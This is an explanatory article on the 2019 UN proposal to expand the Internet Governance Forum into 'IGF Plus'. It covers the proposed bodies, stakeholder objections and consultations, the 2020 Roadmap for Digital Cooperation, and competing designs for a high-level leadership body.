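# The IGF Plus Proposal: The 2019 UN Plan to Strengthen the Internet Governance Forum and What Came of It

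## The Internet Governance Forum and the report that proposed to change it

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF, or the Forum) is an annual meeting where governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts discuss internet policy. Related work continues between meetings. The UN Secretary-General convenes the Forum, and it makes no binding decisions. In June 2019 the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a group of advisers to the Secretary-General, proposed enlarging it into an "IGF Plus", with new bodies that would turn discussion into policy proposals. The Forum gained a Leadership Panel in 2022 and permanent status in December 2025, but the proposal is easiest to understand in light of the Forum as it was in 2019.

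### The Forum as it stood in 2019

The Internet Governance Forum grew out of a disagreement at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in two phases. At the first, in Geneva in December 2003, delegates could not agree on what "internet governance" meant or who should do what about it, so they asked the Secretary-General to set up a working group. Its report informed the second phase, in Tunis in November 2005, where the summit adopted the Tunis Agenda. The agenda defines internet governance broadly, as governments, business and civil society, "in their respective roles", developing and applying the shared principles, rules and procedures that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. In paragraph 72, the summit asked the Secretary-General to convene a new forum for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue". In UN usage, a multi-stakeholder process is open to all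 these groups, unlike a multilateral one, which is among governments.

Paragraph 72 gives the Forum twelve tasks, nearly all of which involve discussion or sharing information, such as discussing public policy issues, helping bodies with overlapping concerns speak to each other, exchanging best practices and publishing the proceedings. One task goes a little further and has the Forum identify emerging issues, bring them to the attention of the relevant bodies and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". Under paragraph 77, the Forum has no oversight function, replaces no existing institution, stays out of the internet's technical operations, and is to be "a neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". Much of the later argument about IGF Plus is about how much these two paragraphs allow the Forum to do.

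In practice the Forum made little use of its power to make recommendations. It says it adopts no resolutions and creates no treaties. For years its main written output was the chair's summary of each meeting. Since 2017 it has also produced "IGF Messages", short statements of the main points from the sessions.

The mandate was also temporary. It initially ran for five years, and the General Assembly renewed it for another five in 2010 and for ten more in 2015, through the end of 2025.

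The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) was one of three bodies that kept the Forum running. It plans the annual meeting, and the Secretary-General appoints its members. In 2019 it had 52 members from governments, business, civil society and the technical community, all serving in a personal capacity. According to the IGF Secretariat's *Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2019 Annual Progress Report* (2020), they met 22 times that year, three of them face to face, and worked mostly on the programme. They reduced about 350 suggestions to three themes (data governance, digital inclusion, and security and stability) and chose about 20 workshops for each theme from more than 300 proposals.

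The secretariat, a small office in Geneva, organises the Forum day to day. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) supervises its staff, manages the money and signs the agreement with each year's host country. UN DESA's *United Nations Funds-in-Trust Project Document*, the plan for running the Forum from 2017 to 2025, provides for seven regular posts in the secretariat, plus consultants. In June 2019 the secretariat had four staff, and the post of executive coordinator, who heads the office, was vacant.

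That vacancy coincided with a shortage of money and may have been partly caused by it. The secretariat receives nothing from the UN's regular budget. Host countries pay most of the cost of the annual meetings, and a trust fund of voluntary donations covers everything else. UN DESA's *Donor's Update on IGF Multi-Donor Multistakeholder Trust Fund* (2019), which officials presented to the MAG the week before the High-level Panel reported, put the year's budget at $2.88 million. Donors had paid or pledged $1.39 million, of which $413,000 had not yet arrived. Governments accounted for 93 per cent of that total, and Germany alone for nearly half, with money to help people from the Global South attend. Disney, the only business donor listed, had given $10,000. UN DESA expected to spend about $1.42 million by the end of the year, roughly half the budget.

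Much of the Forum's work happens between the annual meetings, and UN documents call this intersessional work. In 2019 its two main forms were best practice forums and dynamic coalitions. Best practice forums collect experience on a single issue, which the MAG picks, usually for a year at a time. The four that year covered cybersecurity; local content; gender and access; and the internet of things, big data and artificial intelligence. Dynamic coalitions are looser, and any group of people from different sectors can organise one around a subject and keep it going for years if they follow the Forum's guidelines on openness.

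National and regional initiatives (NRIs) are independent forums that follow the IGF's principles in their own country or region, or among young people. UN DESA counted more than 60 of them in August 2016, and the High-level Panel counted 114 by 2019. No one in Geneva planned this growth, and it is probably the best evidence that people found the format useful. The IGF also recorded 3,679 delegates from 161 countries at its annual meeting in Berlin in November 2019, more than half of them newcomers.

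Who attended the Forum was a bigger concern than how many did. When the MAG asked for views on the 2018 meeting in Paris, participants praised the programme but called the presence of governments and companies regrettably low. UN DESA's statistics showed that 31 countries had no representation at the Forum and another 67 had too little. A working group of the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development had already recommended improvements to the Forum in March 2012, under five headings: the outcomes of meetings, working methods, funding, participation, and links to other organisations. In 2015 the General Assembly was still calling for faster progress on these recommendations.

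### The High-level Panel and its diagnosis

Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Panel in July 2018. Its co-chairs were Melinda Gates, of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, executive chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba. The United Nations stressed that all 20 members were serving in their personal capacities. Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* lists the other 18, who included government ministers from Botswana, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, the economist Jean Tirole, and the digital equality advocate Nanjira Sambuli. Some members had worked within the existing arrangements, including Vinton Cerf, by then at Google, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, and Fadi Chehadé, who had run ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names.

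The High-level Panel's brief was digital cooperation, a much wider subject than the Forum. The term meant how people work together on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology. Guterres also asked the panel for models of such cooperation, to advance the debate about governance. The panel met in New York, Geneva and Helsinki, visited Silicon Valley, China, India and Kenya among other places, and received more than a hundred written contributions. It submitted its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019. Four of the report's five sets of recommendations concern matters such as affordable access for every adult by 2030, help desks for governments, human rights and online security. The fifth, which is based on chapter 4, concerns the mechanisms for cooperation and includes IGF Plus.

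Chapter 4 begins with what people had told the High-level Panel in its consultations. They were dissatisfied with the existing arrangements. They wanted more tangible outcomes, more active participation by governments and companies, more inclusive processes and better follow-up. From this the High-level Panel drew a list of six gaps:

1. Digital issues rank low on many national, regional and global political agendas.
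2. Technical bodies and standard-setting organisations often fail to include small and developing countries, as well as women, indigenous communities, young and old people and people with disabilities. Those who do get a seat may lack the capacity to make use of it.
3. Too many mechanisms cover the same ground, and there is no simple point of entry. This is hardest on anyone with a small budget.
4. Digital technologies cut across fields that separate institutions look after. One body treats data as a matter of technical standards, another as a matter of trade, a third as a matter of human rights, and they do not talk to each other enough.
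5. Policymakers lack reliable data and metrics. Estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime, for instance, ran from $600 billion to $6 trillion.
6. Governments, companies and civil society do not trust one another enough to work together well.

These faults affect the whole field and are not specific to the Forum. The overlap among mechanisms and the split between trade and human rights bodies would exist whether or not the Forum met. The High-level Panel criticizes the Forum itself more briefly in its description of IGF Plus, which the Internet Governance Forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019) reproduces for public comment. The Panel names two shortcomings: the "lack of actionable outcomes" and the limited participation of governments and businesses, especially from small and developing countries.

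The complaint about participation is well supported, both by the Forum's own users and by UN DESA's figures. The complaint about outcomes is harder to assess. It rests on what people said in consultations, and the Tunis Agenda deliberately set up the Forum as a body that does not make decisions, so anyone who wants decisions will find its outcomes lacking however well it works. It is fair to ask whether the Forum's discussions reach the people who do decide, but the High-level Panel offered only an impression of a "missing link" between discussion forums and decision-making bodies, with no measurements.

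None of the six gaps concerns funding, which is odd given the state of the trust fund. Jovan Kurbalija, one of the two executive directors of the High-level Panel's secretariat, presented the report on 19 June 2019 at EuroDIG, the European regional forum, where someone in the audience asked what the recommendations would cost. According to Digital Watch's *Digital cooperation* (2019), he replied that the Panel's members had discussed funding but had made no specific recommendation on how to pay for all the recommendations, and that stakeholders were willing to support the proposed functions.

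### Three models and no agreement

The High-level Panel outlined three possible "architectures" to fill the gaps. One of these, IGF Plus, would keep the Forum and add a Cooperation Accelerator, a Policy Incubator, and an Observatory and Help Desk, alongside an Advisory Group based on the MAG.

The distributed co-governance architecture draws on how engineers have long run the internet's technical side, through bodies such as ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards. Anyone with a stake in an issue could join a network to work on it. Support platforms would host these networks, and a loose "network of networks" would coordinate them. The central idea is to separate designing norms, which the networks would do, from enforcing them. For example, a network working on digital identity could publish a model rule but would have no authority to impose it. Companies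 could choose to follow the rule, and a national regulator could copy it into law or ignore it.

The digital commons architecture draws on the example of the sea and outer space, which states have agreed to treat in some respects as shared and to look after together. Parts of the digital world, such as the internet's common protocols, arguably need the same kind of stewardship. Each issue would have its own track, and a different organisation could lead each one: a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or a multistakeholder forum. The tracks would bring together people who face a problem and people who might solve it. Participants would collect and share what they had learned at an annual meeting, and norms could develop from that experience over time.

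All three models avoid new treaties and regulators and rely on what the High-level Panel called soft governance, meaning principles, standards and other guidance that no one has to obey. They differ on where the work should sit. IGF Plus puts it inside one existing institution with a UN mandate, co-governance gives it to networks that form and dissolve as needed, and the commons model gives it to whichever organisation is best placed to lead on a given issue. IGF Plus could start with a working secretariat, an experienced advisory group and 114 NRIs, but it would also inherit the limits of paragraph 77 and an underfunded trust fund. Co-governance would avoid both problems, but governments might ignore norms from networks they do not belong to. The commons model depends on organisations volunteering to lead, so a subject that no one wants to lead on might well get no track.

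The members of the High-level Panel did not agree on which model was best. They wrote in their summary that they had sought consensus but were not unanimous on every recommendation, though they endorsed the report as a whole. The report therefore presented the models as options. Recommendation 5A asks the Secretary-General to run, "as a matter of urgency", an open consultation on updated mechanisms for global digital cooperation, starting from the options in chapter 4. It suggests a first goal, a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation" to mark the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, and notes that the Secretary-General may appoint a Technology Envoy, but it does not recommend IGF Plus. At EuroDIG, when someone asked whether the Forum might become a decision-making body, Kurbalija said only that more agile policymaking was needed and that it remained to be seen whether IGF Plus or some other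 forum would provide it.

But the three options did not get an equal hearing. That summer the Forum opened its own consultation, ahead of a session on digital cooperation planned for Berlin on 26 November. It posted the full report but sought paragraph-by-paragraph feedback only on Recommendation 5 and the description of IGF Plus, with questions under each proposed body. It asked no separate questions about co-governance or the digital commons. Seven national governments sent written replies, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, as did Microsoft, the Internet Society and the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network. Only IGF Plus had an institution behind it, with a mailing list, a website and a scheduled meeting.

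## The parts of IGF Plus and the objections to each

The High-level Panel described IGF Plus in about a page. It proposed four bodies, a trust fund and a new place within the UN for the secretariat, but it was more specific about what each body would do than about who would staff it or how it would work. William Drake, who directs international studies at the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information, began with this lack of detail in *Considerations on the High-Level Panel's "Internet Governance Forum Plus" Model* (2019), a post on CircleID. The report's three models together took up three of its 47 pages. Drake accepted that a brief outline can be a reasonable start, since the working group that proposed the Forum in 2005 had not given much detail either. But the Forum was mainly meant for discussion and learning, and he thought a system for producing policies and norms needed more explanation.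 He still expected some people to find IGF Plus the most viable of the three models, because the Forum already had a UN mandate, some institutional structure and supporters in government and elsewhere.

### The Advisory Group

The Advisory Group would be based on the MAG and do much the same job, producing a programme and a list of priorities. According to the description the IGF posted for comment in *About the Report* (2019), the Secretary-General would appoint its members for three years, on the advice of member states and stakeholder groups, with a balance of gender, age, region and sector. They would prepare the annual meeting and choose the policy issues for the Forum to focus on that year. Other subjects could still come up, but the chosen ones would get enough attention for the discussion to make progress. Members could also identify debates in other forums that should be connected,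 and issues that no existing organisation covered.

Critics disagreed about whether this was too little work or too much. Drake saw no obvious advantage in dropping "multi-stakeholder" from the group's name, and he expected some people to object that its role stopped at preparing meetings and choosing issues. That reading is a little narrow, since the High-level Panel also wanted members to look for connections with other forums. Carlos Afonso, who runs the Nupef Institute in Rio de Janeiro and was on the MAG at the time, thought this extra task was the problem. He listed 14 initiatives on internet and digital policy since 2012 and said the list was incomplete. He wrote that nearly all MAG members are volunteers with other jobs and could not keep track of so many processes. His objection had some merit, because the programme alone already took up most of the MAG's meetings.

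The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br (2019), whose own members come from several sectors, was satisfied with the mix of people on the MAG. It asked for a more transparent way of choosing members and the chair, a mandate for the MAG to set medium- and long-term agendas, and money for members to take part in work beyond the meetings.

The following year, organisers of 14 national and regional forums ran a survey that drew bolder ideas. In the NRIs Task Force's *Consultations run across the National, Regional, Sub-Regional and Youth IGF Initiatives* (2020), 57 per cent of respondents said the group's structure should differ from the MAG's. One suggestion was a representative for every country, creating a committee of nearly 200. Another was to split the group in two, with a small set of senior figures reporting to the Secretary-General or a technology envoy and a larger set of experts.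 The 2019 model had no such upper tier, though the Secretary-General's Roadmap later proposed one.

### The Cooperation Accelerator

The Cooperation Accelerator would bring together people working on the same issue in different institutions. Its members would come from civil society, business and government, and the High-level Panel also wanted representatives of big technology events such as the Web Summit and Mobile World Congress. Without waiting for requests, members would look for common ground among the Forum's existing coalitions, decide where a new coalition was necessary, and convene coalitions for particular groups, including parliamentarians, young people, the elderly and the media. They would also try to bring debates at the UN and elsewhere closer together. The aim was to create new alliances and reduce duplication.

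Drake doubted that many people could do this job. He observed that everyone wants more coordination but resists being coordinated. Members would need knowledge of many subjects, contacts in many countries, and enough influence to bring governments together in several UN settings at once. The High-level Panel had not explained who would choose them or what status they would have. Appointments to the MAG had sometimes caused arguments, even though the MAG was apparently only a conference programme committee.

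CGI.br was more favourable. It thought the Accelerator could respond to requests and seek out partners. It wanted to add representatives of the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization, UNESCO and similar bodies to the members the High-level Panel had suggested. It also wanted people from the Forum's best practice forums, dynamic coalitions and regional meetings to take part, at least occasionally. These additions would be an improvement, because trade show organisers can offer an audience but have no say over telecommunications standards or trade rules. CGI.br also warned that the Accelerator's work was close to the Advisory Group's and asked for clear limits on each.

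According to the IGF's report of its main session on digital cooperation (2019), some people at the Forum's Berlin meeting in November 2019 wanted the Accelerator to have a narrower role, coordinating initiatives such as the Paris Call, on security in cyberspace, and the Christchurch Call, on terrorist content online. Participants also suggested liaison officers between the MAG and other institutions. That would be cheaper than a new body. Several respondents to the 2020 survey similarly said the MAG could do much of the Accelerator's work itself, together with the best practice forums and dynamic coalitions.

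### The Policy Incubator

The Policy Incubator was the most ambitious part of the model and the one meant to answer the complaint about outcomes. It would have no fixed membership. Anyone with a stake in a particular issue could be involved, and the work would go roughly like this:

1. Someone reports what they believe is a gap in regulation.
2. The Incubator checks whether existing norms and regulations could fill it.
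3. If they could not, it forms a policy group of interested stakeholders.
4. The group sends proposals to governments and other bodies that make decisions.
5. The Incubator monitors the results through feedback from the bodies that adopt and implement the proposals.

Nothing in this process is legally binding. The High-level Panel saw the Incubator as a way to keep work on a problem moving from the discussion that identifies it to an institution that can act on it.

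Even the second step could take years. Drake recalled that the UN's Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation had argued for a long time over whether internet policy had any gaps, and had closed without agreement. Regulation is also specialised work that governments have already divided among agencies. If someone other than the responsible agency made the request, that agency might not welcome help from a Forum group. Drake assumed that the Incubator would screen out trolls and people promoting private agendas, but the High-level Panel had not set any criteria for this. The consultation showed why criteria might be useful. One of the longest comments the Forum received online recommended that it adopt a patented system of web portals called Search Skate.

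Another objection was that the Forum already did much of this. The Association for Progressive Communications argued in its *Contribution to the Secretary-General's Roadmap on the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2020) that best practice forums and dynamic coalitions had come "quite a long way" towards an Accelerator, an Incubator and an Observatory. For example, the best practice forum on gender and access had written recommendations on online gender-based violence in 2015 and 2016, and a dynamic coalition on community connectivity had helped build a worldwide movement of local, community-run internet providers. Afonso agreed that these groups had been trying to do the Incubator's work almost since the Forum began. He thought they needed qualified staff to collect and consolidate what they produced.

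APC still supported IGF Plus. It wanted the incubators to strengthen the Forum's role in developing policy so that governments would see a clear value in it. Its examples show that volunteers can write recommendations and build a movement, but APC did not report whether any government had adopted the recommendations on gender-based violence. The examples therefore don't demonstrate the link to decision-makers that the High-level Panel thought was missing.

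CGI.br thought governments and companies were the main obstacle. The Tunis Agenda already allowed the Forum to make recommendations, but CGI.br wrote that it had never done so, mainly because some groups were not interested. (This is compatible with APC's account if a best practice forum's work counts as its contributors' own and not as a recommendation by the whole Forum.) Governments and companies preferred narrower venues where their role was clearer. CGI.br warned that the new model would not help unless that changed. It also noted that soft governance had succeeded mainly on technical matters and had not yet been shown to work on privacy, hate speech and disinformation, where much depends on local law and culture.

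This is the most serious objection to the Incubator, because more staff or a better procedure would not solve it. The High-level Panel proposed to address low participation by giving governments, companies and civil society their own discussion tracks. CGI.br doubted that this would be enough and asked for a proper study of why these groups stayed away.

### The Observatory and Help Desk

The High-level Panel combined two different services in the Observatory and Help Desk and did not specify any members for it. The Observatory would monitor trends, collect good practice and publish data on digital policy. The Help Desk would take requests from people dealing with a crisis, drafting a law or looking for policy advice, and direct them to an organisation that could help, including the regional and global help desks that the panel recommended elsewhere in its report. It would also coordinate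 training that other organisations provided.

Few people objected to the Observatory's purpose. Drake had long favoured a clearing house for information and thought the Forum a natural home for one. Others had already tried the idea, though, most successfully in the Geneva Internet Platform's Digital Watch Observatory. The Help Desk worried him more because it could require a large bureaucratic unit, some of its tasks were politically sensitive, and other international organisations already did some of its work.

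CGI.br wanted to separate the Observatory from the Help Desk. It supported the Observatory, which could draw on the regular reports that national and regional forums already sent to the secretariat, and suggested that the Accelerator coordinate training instead. It did not think the Help Desk, as proposed, was feasible within the Forum, because too many organisations were involved and it was unclear which of them would help in a crisis or influence the drafting of a country's laws. Afonso went further and wrote that the Observatory, the Help Desk and the Accelerator all belonged outside the Forum. Monitoring so many processes would take full-time specialists, and he was not convinced that they should work for a UN-led forum.

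The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) responded through BASIS, its initiative on the information society. It called for an impact analysis before anyone created a general policy help desk, and wanted to know first how existing efforts could be strengthened. ICC was commenting on the regional and global help desks, but the concern applies equally to one at the Forum. Digital issues range from education to finance and technical standards, and ICC thought training worked best when it was focused and run by people who knew the subject. It also favoured more cooperation among existing organisations over creating new ones.

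According to the IGF's *Consultation on the follow-up on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Panel* (2020), some supporters replied at a meeting in Geneva in January 2020 that the Help Desk could build on the secretariat's work and on other observatories, and help to connect them in a network. This is a fair reply for the Observatory, but helping a government draft legislation is harder to fit into a mandate that consists almost entirely of discussion and sharing information. The organisers of the 2019 consultation had asked how to answer the concern that the proposal would add an operational side to the Forum. CGI.br answered that the UN would have to change the wording of the mandate to make room for the Help Desk, the Accelerator and the Incubator. It did not see this as a problem, since the Tunis Agenda already provided for periodic review of the Forum.

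### The Trust Fund and the secretariat

The High-level Panel proposed paying for IGF Plus through a dedicated trust fund, with contributions from governments, international organisations and companies. It did not set a budget, a minimum or a scale of contributions. The Forum already had a voluntary trust fund, which as of June 2019 had covered only about half of the year's budget. The consultation's organisers asked whether the model could be implemented at all with voluntary donations, given that the existing fund had historically been too small for the Forum's basic needs.

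CGI.br gave the most detailed answer on funding. It wanted the UN to provide permanent funding, supplemented by regular contributions from governments and international organisations, with the trust fund paying for special projects. It also wanted professional fundraisers to take over the job from volunteers on the MAG. In Berlin, Germany announced €1 million for the Forum over three years. That is about a third of a million euros a year, far less than the 2019 shortfall, and the new bodies would have added to the Forum's costs.

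The High-level Panel also wanted to link the secretariat to the Office of the Secretary-General, on the grounds that digital policy involves the whole UN system. At the time, the secretariat's staff answered to UN DESA. The panel did not specify whether the link would mean a new reporting line, a move to New York or just better access. Several people in Berlin liked the idea, and some of them asked what it would involve.

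### An invented example: election deepfakes

To see how the parts might work together, suppose a small island state is five months from an election when fabricated videos of a candidate start to spread on a foreign company's platform. The electoral commission, which has one lawyer and no technology policy staff, writes to the Help Desk.

The Help Desk is meant to forward the request, perhaps to a regional help desk or a UN agency. With luck, the commission gets examples of other countries' laws within a few weeks. But the regional help desk may not exist yet, and a UN agency is not obliged to act on the request.

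Suppose the commission gets its examples and finds that none of them would require the company to label or remove the videos. It believes this is a regulatory gap, so it turns to the Policy Incubator. The High-level Panel did not describe how a case would move from the Help Desk to the Incubator, so the commission may have to submit a new request. The Incubator then checks whether existing election law, privacy law and the company's own rules are enough. The company says they are, but several civil society groups disagree. If nobody can settle the question, the request goes no further.

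If the Incubator finds a gap, it forms a policy group. The Accelerator could help by finding election officials in other countries with the same problem, and the Advisory Group could make deepfakes a focus issue at the next annual meeting, although that may come after the vote. The company can decline to join, and without it the group may write a rule that sounds good but that no platform can carry out.

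Suppose the company does join, and the group proposes a rule requiring platforms to label fabricated videos of candidates and answer an electoral commission within 24 hours. The proposal goes to the island's parliament, other governments and the platforms, none of which has to reply. Parliament could pass the rule, but a company with no office or staff in the country might ignore it. The Incubator might have no record of the failure, because it would rely on feedback from bodies that had adopted its proposals. There is also no budget for the staff time that all these steps need.

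The process could still be worthwhile. A model rule might help the next country to hold an election, and the commission would have met people who could advise it. But the commission would probably not get help in time for its own vote unless the organisations involved already wanted to provide it.

### Who answered the 2019 consultation

Many of these objections came from the IGF's consultation. Anyone with an account on the Forum's website could comment there, and organisations could email longer papers. According to the IGF's notes on a planning call (2019), the MAG chair told members that fewer than ten submissions had arrived, with the deadline set for 30 September. After several organisations showed interest, the IGF moved the deadline to 14 October.

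The consultation's final list has 25 written contributions, two of them from the French foreign ministry. Seven governments replied, six from Europe and one from Australia. The other respondents included the Japanese company Mercari, business associations, civil society groups, broadcasters, a few individuals, and technical organisations such as RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions. No national government from Africa, Asia or Latin America was on the list. Low participation by governments of small and developing countries was one of the faults IGF Plus was supposed to correct, and the consultation had the same fault. The respondents chose to answer a questionnaire on the Forum's website, so they cannot be taken to represent internet users or governments in general.

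According to the IGF, participants at the Berlin session that followed widely supported IGF Plus, wanted more stable funding, particularly for the secretariat, and thought the Forum should remain bottom-up. Few discussed the two rival models. Not all business groups were wary of IGF Plus, and the United States Council for International Business had backed it in an online comment. Participants disagreed mainly about outcomes. Several speakers wanted the Forum to produce something that decision-makers could act on, and some insisted that it should not become a decision-making body. A non-binding recommendation would meet both demands, at least in theory.

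The 2020 survey by the NRIs Task Force had a similar result. Of its 111 respondents, 85 per cent preferred IGF Plus to the other models and 84 per cent wanted the Forum to issue recommendations. It reached people the 2019 consultation missed, since 39 per cent of respondents were from Africa. But the survey targeted people with long experience of the Forum and its regional offshoots, who could be expected to prefer the model built around it. Many respondents also advised spending scarce money on best practice forums and dynamic coalitions before creating anything new.

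A separate UN team following up on the High-level Panel's whole report emailed more than 400 organisations and governments and received written feedback from over 80. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's feedback summary also found more support for IGF Plus than for its rivals, along with a worry that a body trying to be both multilateral and multistakeholder might do neither very well. It reported that larger countries resisted the political commitments in Recommendation 5, which had been less visible in the Forum's own discussions. Many smaller states were interested in carrying out the more controversial proposals on digital governance, but were unwilling to oppose a major power over them, no matter how many other small states joined them.

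## From the 2020 Roadmap to the Leadership Panel

António Guterres responded to the High-level Panel with his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, launched on 11 June 2020, but did not choose one of the panel's three models. In paragraph 68 of the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), he wrote that there appeared to be "momentum" for IGF Plus, but that discussions were continuing and some people still wanted to examine the other two models. Governments were considering a trial of distributed co-governance at the national or regional level.

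Paragraph 93 of the Roadmap lists seven ideas for making the Forum "more responsive and relevant". In paragraph 94, Guterres supported all seven and said he intended to implement them "as appropriate" while talks about the models continued. This committed him to reforming the Forum but not to adopting IGF Plus.

| Paragraph 93 | Measure | Counterpart in the 2019 model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A "strategic and empowered" multistakeholder high-level body to address urgent issues, coordinate follow-up and relay proposals to decision-makers | No equivalent body, though the Cooperation Accelerator and Policy Incubator would have done similar work |
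| (b) | A more focused agenda, with a limited number of strategic policy issues | Yes: the Advisory Group would choose focus issues each year |
| (c) | A high-level segment and tracks for ministers or parliamentarians, with more actionable outcomes | Partly: governments, companies and civil society would have their own discussion tracks |
| (d) | Stronger links with national, regional and youth forums | No specific body or procedure |
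| (e) | Better integration of the programme with intersessional policy work, to support the Roadmap's other priorities | Partly: the Accelerator would work with the Forum's existing coalitions |
| (f) | Long-term funding, through a new fundraising strategy | Yes: the dedicated trust fund |
| (g) | More visibility, a stronger corporate identity and better reporting to other UN bodies | Only indirectly, through the secretariat's link to the Secretary-General's office |

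Paragraph 93 does not mention the Accelerator, the Incubator, or the Observatory and Help Desk by name. But in paragraphs 83 and 84 of the Roadmap, Guterres proposed a digital training network that could do the Help Desk's main job, directing requests for help to organisations able to provide it. The International Telecommunication Union and the UN Development Programme would lead a joint facility for this work. That would put the work outside the Forum, where Afonso thought a help desk belonged, but still inside the UN.

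Most of the list was uncontroversial, but people argued about 93(a) over the next 18 months because a body that relays the Forum's recommendations may also have to decide which ones matter.

### The options paper

The governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates, together with the office of a special adviser to Guterres, led the follow-up to Recommendation 5 as "co-champions". The co-champions heard from more than 100 countries, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Grasping the opportunities of digital technology* (2020). They presented their options paper to Guterres on 3 September 2020, almost three months after he had endorsed a high-level body in the Roadmap.

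*Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation*, a July 2020 draft by the governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates, reported that IGF Plus had received "by far the most support". It proposed a small leadership group, "similar to an executive committee", alongside the MAG. The group would include business leaders and academics, comment on the Forum's outcomes, build links with other organisations and advise the MAG on the programme. The draft also suggested, as an alternative for further discussion, giving the MAG a stronger leadership role.

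The co-champions also trimmed the rest of IGF Plus, keeping the Accelerator as a dedicated structure but preferring to develop the existing dynamic coalitions and best practice forums instead of creating an Incubator. A help desk could forward requests to other organisations. *EuroDIG update on Recommendation 5A/B* (Carvell, 2020) summarised the final paper's criteria as building on existing structures, avoiding duplication and keeping the architecture simple. A leadership group and an Accelerator do not fit the first criterion very well. Carvell also reported that the paper ruled out direct UN funding because stakeholders did not support it, which left the Forum dependent on voluntary donations.

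### Three designs for the high-level body

A working group of the MAG replied at the end of September. Its paper, the IGF Multistakeholder Advisory Group's *Response to the paper on "Options for the Future of Digital Cooperation"* (2020), welcomed the Forum's central place but showed that members disagreed about the Forum's leadership. Some thought that well-known people could speak directly to their peers in decision-making bodies. Others feared that such people would eclipse the Forum, distance it from its community and compete with the MAG. The group drafted three designs but reached no consensus on which to recommend.

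The first was a separate body beside the MAG, with about 25 members. They would be senior ministers, heads of organisations or other prominent people, and their own staff would help them prepare. They would carry messages between the Forum and decision-makers and give the MAG strategic advice, but would not take decisions for the Forum. The MAG would remain responsible for the programme, and each body's chair would sit on the other to keep the two connected. This design was appealing because a minister can usually get a meeting that a volunteer on the MAG can't. It was also the design most open to the objection that a new body would compete with the MAG. Several members found 25 people too many, while others replied that a much smaller body could not represent every region and sector. Some also pointed out that requiring members to run an organisation might exclude prominent academics and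 civil society figures.

The second design, "MAG Plus", would create a leadership team of five or six people inside a reformed MAG of 40 to 50 others. The MAG's chair would lead the team, which would answer to the whole group and to the wider community. Its government members would be senior officials or ambassadors, a step below the ministers in the first design. This design was the simplest way to avoid creating a rival to the MAG, but the team would have to run the programme as well as reach out to decision-makers. With five or six seats, it would also struggle to balance regions, sectors and genders. At a later consultation, supporters of a separate body argued that the two jobs were too different for one group.

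The third design combined both bodies in a single leadership council of about 50 people, roughly 20 in a high-level tier and 30 in the MAG. The high-level tier would take the Forum's messages to decision-makers and bring their views into its agenda, while the MAG would organise the annual programme. The two would keep in touch through joint meetings. The UN's planned Envoy on Technology, a new adviser to its senior leadership, could chair both the high-level tier and the whole council, with the MAG's chair as vice-chair. The paper also suggested an optional management committee to oversee money and administration. Some members worried that this committee and a set of vice-chairs would separate the leaders from everyone else. The structure was also complicated for an organisation whose secretariat was short of staff.

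All three designs kept the high-level body within the Tunis Agenda's mandate. None gave it power to make policy for the Forum.

### Civil society responses and the 2021 consultations

Some civil society groups were open to stronger leadership. In its response to the options paper, APC wrote that an empowered body could better connect discussion with decision-making. But it worried about a top-down structure cut off from the Forum's community and asked for clear lines of accountability. APC also found it "difficult if not impossible" to imagine IGF Plus succeeding without a radically different approach to funding.

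Several organisations made a similar case in a joint statement to a Forum session on 12 November 2020, published by the digital rights group Access Now (2020). They welcomed high-level engagement but not a top-down approach, and asked how the new group would be accountable and how it would relate to the MAG. They wanted a proper consultation on the reforms and objected that stakeholders had little say in choosing the Envoy on Technology.

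A consultation on 93(a) followed on 22 February 2021 and drew 226 participants, according to the IGF's *Open Consultation on the Proposed Multi-stakeholder High-Level Body* (2021). Maria Francesca Spatolisano, an assistant secretary-general at UN DESA who was also running the Envoy's office, gave the UN's main reason for the new body, which was the opportunity to reach people who had an important role to play but had not yet taken part in the Forum. Her colleague Yu Ping Chan said that nobody had envisaged a body that would be separate from the Forum or replace the MAG. The consultation was meant to wrap up the process so that a proposal could go to Guterres for "consideration and action".

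Some participants thought there had been enough consultations, though many others wanted more. Of the three designs, MAG Plus drew some favourable comments, followed by the two-tier council. Some opposed any body that could translate and prioritise the Forum's discussions for intergovernmental organisations, because they thought it would downgrade the Forum. One participant said that the Tunis Agenda already gave the Forum most of the proposed functions. The MAG had tried to perform many of them but had become more of a programme committee, partly for lack of resources. On this view, the Forum's national and regional offshoots could amplify its messages without a new body.

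UN DESA and the IGF Secretariat then prepared a questionnaire with the Envoy's office. UN DESA sent it to all member states, and other stakeholders could also reply. It was open for two weeks, from 24 February to 9 March, and received 84 contributions. The IGF's *Consultations on Paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021) summarised them:

- Businesses strongly supported a body within the MAG, and several proposed eight members, two from each stakeholder group.
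- Governments ranged from strong opposition to strong support. A few suggested including the past, present and future host countries.
- Civil society was divided. Some groups feared that the body would start setting norms for digital policy, while others were in favour.
- The technical community was also split. Those who accepted a separate body wanted no more than ten members.

Across all groups, a body within the MAG seemed to have the most support. The IGF did not publish a count for this question, so the size of the lead is unknown. With only 84 self-selected respondents, the replies cannot show what the Forum's community as a whole wanted, but they were the best evidence available on the choice Guterres had to make.

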